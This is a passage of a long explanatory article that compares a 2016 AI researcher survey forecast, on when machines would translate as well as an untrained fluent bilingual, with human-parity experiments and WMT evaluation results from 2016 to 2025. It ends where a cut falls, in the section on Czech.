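# The AI Impacts survey milestone on translation: matching a fluent but untrained human translator

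## What the survey asked and what researchers forecast

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, including when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. One milestone was translating about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would reach it by 2024. AI Impacts asked the same question again in 2022 and 2023.

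The date has passed, so anyone can compare the forecast with what translation systems do. The comparison depends on the question's exact wording, because the published headline described a harder task than the one the researchers were asked about.

### The task in the question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the 2016 results and printed the wording of every task in an appendix. In the translation task, the machine has to be "about as good" as someone who speaks both languages fluently but is "unskilled at translation". The appendix also gives the task a short label, "Translate (vs. amateur human)", which leaves out the fluency. The label and the full wording describe the same milestone, though a reader could easily take them for two, one easier and one harder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues),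 which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, used the label "fluent amateur" in its charts and "bilingual but untrained translator" in its appendix. That last wording is the clearest, and "untrained bilingual" is a convenient name for the person.

The wording contains five conditions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The milestone compares AI with a bilingual person who has no training in translation. Such people are common, and include the grown-up children of immigrants who translate letters from the bank for their families. They understand the source and write natural sentences, but haven't learned what professionals learn about register, terminology or checking their own work. AI Impacts did not specify whether the person may use a dictionary, how long they have, or whether they know the subject. They may well stumble over technical terms in a drug leaflet or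 a lease, so the human standard could be lower for specialised text than it seems.

"About as good" allows a small shortfall, and the 2023 appendix label even reads "nearly as well". A careful test that found machines slightly worse than untrained bilinguals would therefore still count in favour of the milestone. AI Impacts named no judge or scoring method, so anyone grading the forecast has to choose both.

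The machine must also handle "most types of text". It could fail on poetry alone and still qualify, but doing well only on news articles would not be enough. It is unclear whether to count all types equally or weight them by how much of each people translate. The choice matters if machines do well on the common types and badly on the rare ones.

The task covers "most popular languages", which excludes languages with few speakers. AI Impacts gave Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult languages that are included. The wording doesn't specify which language pairs or directions count. Twenty popular languages, including English, make 380 combinations of source and target, of which only 38 involve English. The task could be read strictly as requiring most of the 380, or leniently as requiring only translation into and out of English.

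The last condition, feasibility, is easy to miss because it is in the survey's instructions rather than the task description. A task counted as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would want to. The milestone can therefore be met without anyone releasing or selling such a system. A working system proves that the task was feasible, probably some months before the system appeared. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that the task is not feasible, since a lab might have had the means and used them for something else. The milestone also has no cost requirement, although in the same survey AI Impacts defined general human-level machine intelligence as doing every task both better and more cheaply than people.

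### Terms from translation research

Almost all the evidence on the milestone uses the vocabulary of people who build and test translation systems. In neural machine translation, a neural network learns to translate by training on a large collection of texts paired with their translations. A large language model, or LLM, is a general text model that can translate on request but was not built only for translation. Either could meet the milestone, because the wording does not restrict the system's design.

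A reference translation is a human translation of a test text. Researchers either score a machine's output against it or have raters judge both translations without knowing which is which. Its quality depends on who wrote it and how carefully.

Human parity means that raters' scores for machine and human translations show no statistically significant difference. This can happen because the translations are equally good or because the test was too small to detect a gap. The human translators also vary between studies, from experienced professionals to people working fast for little money.

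A machine that matches a competent professional translator would exceed the milestone's human standard, at least for the languages and texts tested. Matching a carelessly made reference translation is weaker evidence. A machine that does worse than professionals may still match an untrained bilingual, so falling short of professionals does not by itself show that the milestone is unmet.

### The 2016 forecast

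The 2016 team invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between early May and late June, 352 of them (21%) responded. Each respondent received four of the 32 tasks at random, and 42 people gave forecasts for translation. The team selected them for having published in machine learning, regardless of whether they knew about translation.

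AI Impacts asked the question in two ways. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists each group's median answers, which are converted to calendar years below.

| Respondents asked for dates | Respondents asked for probabilities |
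|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2019 (3 years) | 50% chance by 2026 (10 years) |
| 50% chance by 2023 (7 years) | 65% chance by 2036 (20 years) |
| 90% chance by 2031 (15 years) | 94.5% chance by 2066 (50 years) |

The two groups' forecasts are only three years apart at even odds, but the gap widens at higher probabilities. The people who gave dates were 90% sure of success by 2031, while the people who gave probabilities still saw about one chance in three of failure in 2036. Chance could explain part of this, since each group had only about twenty people if random assignment split them evenly. It can't explain all of it, because Grace and colleagues found that phrasing affected the answers to all their forecasting questions, and on most tasks people asked for probabilities gave later forecasts. The two phrasings are logically equivalent, and the researchers knew of no good reason to trust one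 over the other, so they averaged the results.

The averaging works like this. Every respondent supplies three points, each a number of years paired with a probability. To these the analysts fit a gamma cumulative distribution, a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another for how far it stretches in time. They choose the parameters by least squares, that is, so as to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. If Fᵢ(t) is the fitted curve for respondent i, the aggregate forecast for n respondents is

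F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the date that people quote is the point where F(t) reaches 50%.

Two invented respondents show what this does. Anna gives exactly the dates in the left column of the table. A gamma curve fits her answers well, passing through about 12%, 50% and 91% at her three dates. Ben gives the probabilities in the right column. His curve passes through about 50%, 69% and 91%, since no gamma curve matches all three of his numbers. Eight years out, Anna's curve is at roughly 58% and Ben's is at 44%. Their average is 51%, so the pooled curve reaches 50% a little before then.

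The averaged curve for the 42 respondents reached 50% at 8 years, or 2024. Grace and colleagues called this figure a "median", which has misled some readers because it is not the middle respondent's answer. Among those who gave dates, that answer was 7 years.

A forecast that gives the milestone an even chance by 2024 also gives it an even chance of coming later. The forecast would not have been wrong in any simple sense if the milestone arrived in 2022 or 2027, and one outcome is only weak evidence of how good the forecasters were. Because the forecast was about when the task would be feasible, a lab could also demonstrate it somewhat after the deadline. The respondents answered in the middle of 2016, so eight years runs to the middle of 2024, and a lab that started then could have finished in the first half of 2025 and still shown that the task was feasible on time.

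The same survey included two other translation tasks. One was to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts could, using a single bilingual document. Researchers forecast a 50% chance of this within 16.6 years. The other was to translate speech in a new language learned only from subtitled films, for which they forecast a 50% chance within 10 years.

### From the question to the headline

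Most people who know of the forecast learned of it somewhere other than the appendix. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years", and gave translating languages by 2024 as their first example. Under the chart of milestones, they added that each milestone requires AI to achieve or surpass "human expert/professional performance".

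Neither description fits the translation task. They replace "about as good" with "outperform" and a 50% chance with an unqualified "will". The first compares AI with humans in general and the second with an expert, but the task specifies an untrained bilingual. They also omit the restriction to most types of text and most popular languages.

The slip in the caption is understandable, because the chart covers a mix of tasks. Several do involve people at the top of their trade, such as the best Go players or a voice actor whose recording an expert listener can't tell from the machine's. Others, including translation, have a lower standard. The laundry task requires the speed and skill of the median clothing store employee, and the speech transcription task requires those of "a typical human". The caption does refer readers to the full descriptions in the appendix, but more people read a caption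 than an appendix.

The 42 respondents did not forecast when machines would beat professional translators. A reader who starts from the abstract will judge the forecast by that standard, and may call it a failure if machines fall short. Nobody else in the survey made that forecast either, since the four occupations on its list were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI Impacts cautioned that machines should master a narrow task well before an occupation with a similar name, giving the example of "math research" and a hypothetical "math researcher". By the same reasoning, a forecast for the job of translator would presumably have been later than 2024.

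### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in the summer of 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers contacted, again authors at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In October 2023 the group expanded the survey to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each task now received around 250 estimates, about six times as many as translation had in 2016. The translation task kept exactly the same wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explained in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought machines had already done them.

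The forecasts from these later rounds are harder to pin down, and it is easy to compare the wrong numbers. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, lists median predictions for translation of 2023 from the first survey, in 2016, and 2027 from the second, in 2022. The 2023 figure is the raw median of the respondents who named dates, 7 years from 2016, not the aggregate forecast of 2024. The 2027 figure is presumably the same kind of median, 5 years from 2022. On that measure, the expected date moved four years later in the six years between the surveys.

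Grace and colleagues plotted the 2023 survey's aggregate date for translation on a chart without printing the year, but the order of the milestones shows that the even-odds date was 2028 or earlier. Translation comes ninth, ahead of building a payment processing website and fine-tuning a language model, and the aggregate forecast gave both of those at least even odds by 2028.

The chart also shows the translation milestone moving closer between 2022 and 2023, as one would expect after the release of ChatGPT, but the evidence that researchers changed their minds is weak. Among respondents who named dates, the average wait, with extreme answers trimmed, fell by 2.69 years, with an uncertainty interval from a 7.62-year decrease to a 2.25-year increase (p = 0.258). Surveying more conferences probably had little effect on the result, since respondents from the four added venues differed from those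 at the original two by only half a year on translation.

Compared with the 2016 survey, though, the forecast for translation seems to have moved later. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found later dates for 15. They did not list the 15, but translation is probably one of them, because matching the old date of 2024 would have required people answering in October 2023 to give a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within little more than a year.

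Two further surveys have added nothing to this series so far. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts warns that they reworded many of the questions, which makes much of their data unfit for direct comparison. That is a serious obstacle, given how much a change of phrasing moved the answers in 2016. The other survey was run in 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that its results "should be out soon", in reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The front page of the AI Impacts blog, where the newest post dates from 31 October 2025, does not list them.

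Alexander, who marked the milestone as unmet in 2023, gives a good reason not to treat the 2027 forecast as evidence that machines in 2022 still fell short of untrained bilinguals. The 2022 respondents also predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. But a program called Pluribus had beaten a field including a former champion in 2019, and all three judges of the forecasts accepted that as success. Alexander suspects that researchers asked about a moderately difficult task tend to answer "five to ten years" regardless of the year. The translation forecasts fit that pattern, at 7 years in 2016 and 5 in 2022. If he is right, the later surveys mostly reflect forecasters' habits and are weak evidence of how good machine translation was at the time.

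## Experiments that claimed human parity, and their re-tests, 2016 to 2020

In September 2016, a few months after the first survey, Google published an experiment in which its new system translated almost as well as bilingual people in some languages. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its system matched professional translators, but other researchers re-tested that result with stricter methods and did not find parity. In 2020 a team led from Charles University in Prague reported that its system conveyed meaning better than a professional agency. These experiments are the earliest good evidence on the survey's milestone, though none was designed to test it.

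### Google's system against bilingual people

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) compared a new neural network with the phrase-based system that Google Translate then used, which translated short sequences of words. One part of the network turns the whole source sentence into a list of vectors. Another part produces the translation one word fragment at a time, giving more weight to the parts of the source that matter for the next fragment.

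The team took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news websites for each of six language directions. Raters fluent in both languages saw three translations of each sentence side by side, from the old system, the new system and a person who was also fluent in both languages. They scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A 4 meant the translation kept most of the sentence's meaning but might have grammar mistakes.

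| Direction | Old system | New system | Human | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

Wu and colleagues described this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, which is a little misleading because the raters gave scores and did not count errors. The percentages match how much of the gap between the old system and the human translators the new system closed. From English to Spanish, for example, the old system scored 0.62 points below the humans, and the new system scored 0.54 points above the old one.

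The paper's subtitle claimed to bridge the gap between human and machine translation. The system scored within 0.1 points of the human translators in two language directions, but almost 0.4 points below them in both Chinese directions. In their conclusion, Wu and colleagues claimed more cautiously that the system approached "average bilingual human translators on some of our test sets".

Google's experiment had the human standard closest to the milestone's of any in this period, since the team described its translators as fluent and of varying proficiency, not as professionals. "About as good" seems a fair description of the results in the two best directions. However, the task was easier than the milestone's, because the team used sentences it called "relatively simplistic and isolated". The team also noticed that raters did not always understand a sentence without its context, and left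 longer passages for future work.

### Microsoft's claim of parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, made a stronger claim about one of the directions Google had found hardest. Their system combined several neural networks. Some learned partly by translating Chinese into English and back, and some produced a draft and then revised it. A final step picked the best candidate translation for each sentence.

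The team considered two definitions of parity. Under the intuitive one, a bilingual person judges the machine's translation to be equivalent to the human's. The team adopted the usual statistical definition, that the two sets of scores do not differ significantly, which is easier to meet in a small experiment.

For the scoring they used direct assessment. A rater sees a source sentence and one translation, and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how accurately the translation conveys the meaning. Some people are more generous than others, so the analysts standardise each score:

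z = (score − that rater's average) / that rater's standard deviation

They then average the z-scores for each system and test whether the differences could be due to chance. Microsoft hired 15 bilingual crowd workers as raters for each round and included deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive raters. The sentences came from the news test set of the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

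| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch, by a commercial vendor | 68.5 |
| Google Translate's output after human correction | 67.3 |
| Best system in the 2017 WMT comparison | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human reference translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference at the top was not significant, so by the team's definition the system had reached parity. They repeated the comparison on three other samples of sentences, and the human translation scored higher than the same system each time, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was significant either, but the human lead in all three samples makes a true tie less convincing.

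The bottom row is a useful check on Google's claim. A year after Google wrote of bridging the gap, raters scored its public translation service 14 points below a human translation from Chinese, and 8 points below another that Microsoft considered poor.

Hassan and colleagues also reported that their system was significantly better than "crowd-sourced non-professional translations". These translators probably don't qualify as the untrained bilinguals in the milestone, which requires fluency in both languages. The team complained that many crowd workers have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the two.

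### Chinese sentences that began as English

WMT's organisers used to save money by building one test set for both directions of translation. They took half the articles from Chinese news sites and had them translated into English, and took the other half from English-language sites and had them translated into Chinese. In a Chinese-to-English test, half the "Chinese" sentences were therefore translations from English, which the machine was translating back.

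Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than text originally written in the same language, and researchers call these peculiarities translationese. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) suspected that translationese had made Microsoft's test too easy. In samples of equal length, they found that the ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in the original Chinese than in the Chinese translated from English.

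Five bilingual people then ranked Microsoft's translation, the vendor's human translation and Google's for 49 news articles. For articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's. For those originally written in English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Microsoft had released its ratings, so others could check them for the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the scores by original language. On Chinese originals the human translation averaged 67.1 and the machine 64.3, while on sentences originally written in English the machine averaged 73.8 and the human 70.0. Microsoft had reported a tie because it averaged the two sets together. The result on Chinese originals is more relevant, because people rarely need to translate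 a text back into the language it came from.

The effect extended beyond Chinese. In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) examined three years of WMT data and found that translated source texts raised the machines' scores in all 17 translation directions. Graham and colleagues estimated that the average advantage ranged from under 2 points (Russian to English) to 18 points (English to Latvian).

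Graham and colleagues also found that Microsoft had tested too few different sentences, a problem earlier critics had missed. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings for each translation, but these covered only 181 different sentences, of which only 92 were Chinese originals. If the true difference were about as large as the one in Microsoft's data, a test on 110 sentences would detect it about a third of the time. Graham and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 385 sentences. The human lead on the 92 Chinese originals is also uncertain because the sample is so small.

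### The same translations, judged as sentences and as articles

Microsoft's raters had also seen each sentence on its own, in random order. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how much this mattered. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience to compare the output of Microsoft's best system with the vendor's human translation, using only articles originally written in Chinese. The raters did not know which translation was which, and they compared sometimes single sentences and sometimes whole articles (document-level evaluation, in which raters see the surrounding text).

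Four translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and chose the version that was better English.

| What the raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
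| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

To test for significance, Läubli and colleagues dropped the ties and calculated how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one they saw. When judging meaning in single sentences, raters chose the human translation in 86 of 189 cases, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time. When judging meaning in whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178 cases, which chance would produce only about 3% of the time. By Microsoft's definition, then, the same machine translations reached parity in meaning when translators judged them sentence by sentence but not when they judged whole articles.

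One article, about a new app, shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" across six sentences. The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names consistent. A rater who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name.

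It takes no training to avoid such mistakes, since an untrained bilingual who reads the whole article will realise that it is about one app. The result is therefore some evidence that machines still fell short of untrained bilinguals on Chinese news in 2018, even though the human translation in the experiment came from a professional vendor.

However, the evidence is not very strong. Only four people judged meaning, and one of them preferred the machine on 26 articles and the human on 24. When two raters judged the meaning of the same article, they agreed 49% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Graham and colleagues objected to the low agreement and the small number of articles. A small sample is a bigger problem for a claimed tie than for a test that found a difference, but it still leaves the size of that difference unclear.

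### Which raters, and which human translation

The result also depended on who judged the translations. Two of the raters in Toral's experiment were professional translators, and the other three were bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications. Toral and colleagues converted the raters' rankings into scores, with a larger gap meaning a clearer preference. For articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings gave the human translation a score of 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. The researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues concluded that untrained raters overlook subtle errors, and recommended using professionals.

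That is good advice for testing whether machines match professionals, but it is less obviously right for the milestone, which only requires a translation "about as good" as an amateur's. If bilingual readers can hardly tell the difference between two translations, many people would call them about equally good.

The choice of human translation mattered just as much. The two groups of critics worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second professional translation of the Chinese articles from another vendor, which had a native English speaker polish the text. Against this translation, Microsoft's system no longer lost significantly on meaning, even for whole articles (41% preferred the machine and 50% the human). It still lost heavily on fluency (18% preferred the machine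 and 61% the human). When raters compared the two human translations, 64% preferred the first for meaning and 27% the second.

A bilingual member of the team then marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The first human translation had errors in 81 sentences, the second in 103 and the machine's in 118. By this count, the gap between the two professional vendors (22 sentences) was larger than the gap between the second vendor and the machine (15). The polished version left out words that mattered to the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine. The machine made more errors in word choice and word order.

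Toral and colleagues questioned how professional Microsoft's human translation was. They found phrases in it such as "take a look of", and suspected an inexperienced translator or someone hastily correcting machine output. Microsoft said it had told the translators not to use translation engines. If the critics are right, the human standard was closer to an untrained bilingual than Microsoft intended, and the system's loss to it on whole articles is stronger evidence that the milestone had not been met. But the critics' examples came from Chinese sentences that were themselves clumsy translations, which anyone would have found hard to translate well.

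### A Czech system against a translation agency

By 2020 researchers knew much more about how to run these comparisons, and *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) applied most of the lessons in evaluating CUBBITT, an English-to-Czech system. CUBBITT had already beaten the human reference translation at WMT in 2018, when raters judged isolated sentences. To improve its Czech, the developers machine-translated a large collection of Czech news into English and trained the system on the resulting pairs. This gave it a much larger amount of natural Czech to learn from than human translators had produced for training.

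The new test used 53 news articles, all originally in English. The Czech human translation came from a commercial agency, which confirmed that its translators had not used machine translation. Raters could see the whole English article and scored up to ten consecutive sentences from 0 to 10, without knowing which version was human. The results below come from six professional translators and six other Czech speakers with excellent English.

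| Raters | Judged on | CUBBITT better | Agency better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Meaning | 52% | 26% |
| Non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
| Non-professionals | Overall quality | 41% | 38% |
| Professional translators | Meaning | 49% | 33% |
| Professional translators | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Professional translators | Overall quality | 32% | 56% |

All of these differences were significant except the one in non-professionals' ratings of overall quality. Both groups agreed that CUBBITT conveyed the meaning better and that the agency wrote better Czech. They disagreed on overall quality because professionals gave fluency more weight. CUBBITT added, dropped or distorted meaning less often than the agency. But it translated one sentence at a time, and raters found errors from missing context in 11.7% of its sentences, compared with 5.2% of the agency's.

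CUBBITT's lead in meaning may partly reflect how the agency understood its task. A translator who drops a redundant detail or adds an explanation may help the reader but loses points for meaning. For WMT's 2019 test, the organisers told the agency not to add or remove information, and raters then preferred the human translations to CUBBITT's overall. The raters did not score meaning separately, so CUBBITT's lead in meaning remains untested under those instructions.

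The team also ran what it called a Translation Turing test. Participants saw 100 English sentences, each with one Czech translation, and guessed whether a human or a machine had produced it. Of the 16 people who saw Google Translate's output mixed with human translations, 15 could tell the two apart at a statistically significant level. With CUBBITT's output, only 6 of 15 could, and the 9 who couldn't included three professional translators.

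This is impressive, but as a group the participants could still tell the difference somewhat. Even the least successful was right 56% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. One person could easily score 56% by luck, but it is very unlikely that all fifteen would score at least that well by luck. They were also judging single sentences, which hid CUBBITT's mistakes with context.

Popel and colleagues were fairly cautious about generalizing their results. Human raters judged only English-to-Czech news translations, and the team checked its training methods in French and Polish with an automatic score alone. CUBBITT seemed to do best on business and politics and worst on entertainment and the arts, though 53 articles were too few to be sure. The researchers also expected that highly qualified translators with unlimited time would still beat any machine. Agency translators, by contrast,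 work under time pressure, and many clients can't afford better.

### From professionals and news to the milestone

Apart from Google's, these experiments compared machines with translations bought from a vendor or agency, and none of the researchers measured how much better those translations are than an untrained bilingual's. There is quite a good case that CUBBITT had reached the milestone's human standard for English-to-Czech news. It beat an agency on meaning, and its overall score from all raters averaged 7.4, against the agency's 7.8. An untrained bilingual would probably fall at least that far short of an agency. The case is weaker for Microsoft's system on Chinese news, because the system lost on meaning as well as fluency when raters saw whole articles, and it made some mistakes that an amateur would not.

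The narrow range of texts is a harder objection to answer. Microsoft, its critics and the CUBBITT team used only news, and Google used news and sentences from Wikipedia. News favours machines because developers have a lot of it to train on, and Hassan and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other subjects or languages. Every comparison also paired English with Spanish, French, Chinese or Czech. Even perfect scores would leave most types of text and most popular languages untested.

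## The yearly WMT evaluations, 2019 to 2026

WMT compares translation systems every year. It covers more languages than any of the experiments above and, lately, more kinds of text. Its 2019 results led to claims that machines had matched or beaten human translators in three language directions, but most of these claims failed a re-test. By 2025, on much harder texts, a machine ranked above the human translation in 9 of 15 language pairs. In 2026, human translations made from scratch came first overall, though the best machines were probably about level with them.

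### How WMT ranks people and machines

Each year WMT's organisers gather texts recent enough that the systems are unlikely to have trained on them, and have people translate them. Universities and companies submit machine translations of the same texts, and the organisers add the output of public translation services and LLMs. Raters then score the translations. In many language pairs, the ranking includes the human reference translation alongside the systems.

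The scoring method has changed several times. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the current one, Error Span Annotation. A rater highlights each error in a passage, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. This adds a step to direct assessment, making the rater look for errors before choosing a score.

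The organisers average each system's scores and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one system consistently beat another on the same passages. They group together systems that the test can't separate. In 2025, if a human reference was in the top group, no machine had significantly beaten it.

Sixty systems took part that year, too many for people to rate, so the organisers used automatic scores to pick about 18 for each language pair. These scores predicted the final order poorly. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had the best automatic score in all but one pair, but human raters placed it well below the leaders in several. Its developers had used similar scores to train it, which may explain the difference.

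### The 2019 claims and the re-test

WMT's 2019 test covered only news. Its results led to claims of human parity or "super-human" performance in translating from English into German and Russian, and from German into English.

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) identified three possible problems with the ratings: raters saw little of the text around each sentence, they had limited skill in translation, and the evaluation relied on a reference translation. Toral ran a modified evaluation that addressed these problems and rejected every claim except parity for English–German.

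One direction out of three is a modest result, but the standard was a professional's translation, so machines had probably passed the untrained bilingual in English–German news by 2019. The results in the other two directions don't settle the question.

### Professional raters and MQM

The raters' skill mattered again a year later. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate human and machine translations from WMT's 2020 English–German and Chinese–English tests. The professionals could see whole documents and annotated over 100,000 translated segments. For comparison, the team also collected simple scores on a 7-point scale from professionals and crowd workers.

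The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In this method a rater marks every error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Nobody chooses an overall score, because a formula adds up the errors. The weights vary between studies, and some schemes also vary them by category. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used a simple version:

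penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

Suppose a translated letter about a rent increase has one major error, a wrong date, and two minor ones, a clumsy phrase and a missing comma. Its penalty is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A second translation gets every fact right but has four clumsy phrases, for a penalty of 4. The second translation scores better even though it has more errors. WMT reports these scores as negative numbers, so that higher is better.

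With MQM, the ranking changed, and human translations came out clearly ahead of machine translations. The crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' error counts. Freitag and colleagues concluded that this called earlier findings based on crowd ratings into question. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that MQM raters also agreed with one another better than raters using direct assessment did. It puts the MQM raters' pairwise agreement at 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English.

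This is good evidence that machines still fell short of professionals in 2020, even on news, but it doesn't show how they compared with untrained bilinguals.

### LLMs enter the competition

In 2023 WMT had only two entries based on LLMs, and they did well in most language pairs. GPT-4 was good at informal text written by internet users, but had trouble with legal text and with the gender of speakers.

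A year later the organisers said in the title of their report that the LLM era had arrived but machine translation was not yet solved. By then WMT was testing much more than news. The 2024 English–Russian test had 17 news documents, 8 literary documents, 34 from social media and 111 transcripts of speech, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026).

By 2025 all but one of the outside teams used language models of this kind, and the organisers worried that their tests had become too easy. They made them harder in several ways:

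- A program trained to predict how well a text would be translated picked out the most difficult news, social media and speech documents.
- The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to have more complex and literary language than reports of events.
- The speech came as automatic transcripts of YouTube videos, complete with transcription errors, although teams could also use the videos.
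- Raters judged only the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

The fiction was less demanding. For translation from English, it was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, not selected for difficulty, and machines scored higher on it than on anything else. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that asking raters to mark errors may also produce scores that are too high for a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

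### The 2025 results

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine overall, coming first or joint first among machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. The human reference translation reached the top group in six of the 15 pairs that had one. The table orders the pairs from the largest human lead to the largest machine lead, with the two pairs scored by MQM in the middle.

| Language pair | Best machine | Human reference | Raters |
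|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 87.5 | Experienced translators |
| English–Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 83.1 | Professional translators |
| English–Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 89.2 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 78.5 | Paid crowd |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −4.4 | −3.5 | Professional translators |
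| English–Korean (MQM) | Shy-hunyuan-MT, −2.5 | −1.9 (tie) | Professional translators |
| English–Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | 9.6 | Paid crowd |
| English–Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | 92.6 | Paid crowd |
| Czech–Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | 90.1 | University annotators |
| English–Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | 87.3 | Paid crowd |
| English–Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 84.5 | University annotators |
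| English–Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | 88.7 | Paid crowd |
| English–Chinese | Algharb, 88.4 | 82.1 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech–German | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | 82.8 | University annotators |
| English–Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 70.5 | Paid crowd |

These results are better for the milestone than the count of six and nine suggests. The human reference was alone at the top in five pairs, but two of those involve Icelandic and Estonian, which have too few speakers to count toward the milestone. In the other three, the human lead was small enough that the best machine may well have met the milestone's lower standard. Maasai is also outside the milestone, and its scores mean little because even the human translation got under 10 points out of 100.

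The last column of the table is a reason not to take the machines' wins at face value. The human reference reached the top group in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators and linguists, but in only one of the nine rated by other people. The languages and the quality of the references also differed, so the raters may not be the only cause. But Toral and Freitag had also found that skilled raters saw more of a difference in the human's favour.

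WMT's texts also still cover less than "most types of text". The organisers chose kinds of text that raters could judge without specialist knowledge, which leaves out contracts, patents and medical documents. Tests by outside researchers found that the best systems still had difficulty with specialised terminology, non-standard input and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

### Czech, Chinese and Arabic

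In 2025 WMT tested translation into all three of the difficult languages that AI Impacts had named.

In English–Czech, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked above the human translation on whole documents of several kinds, and DeepSeek-V3 tied with it. Seven years earlier, CUBBITT had beaten a human reference on isolated sentences. WMT lists just one annotator for English–Czech, so one person's taste may have decided the order. Machines also ranked first in Czech–Ukrainian, which seven people rated, and in Czech–German, which only one person rated.

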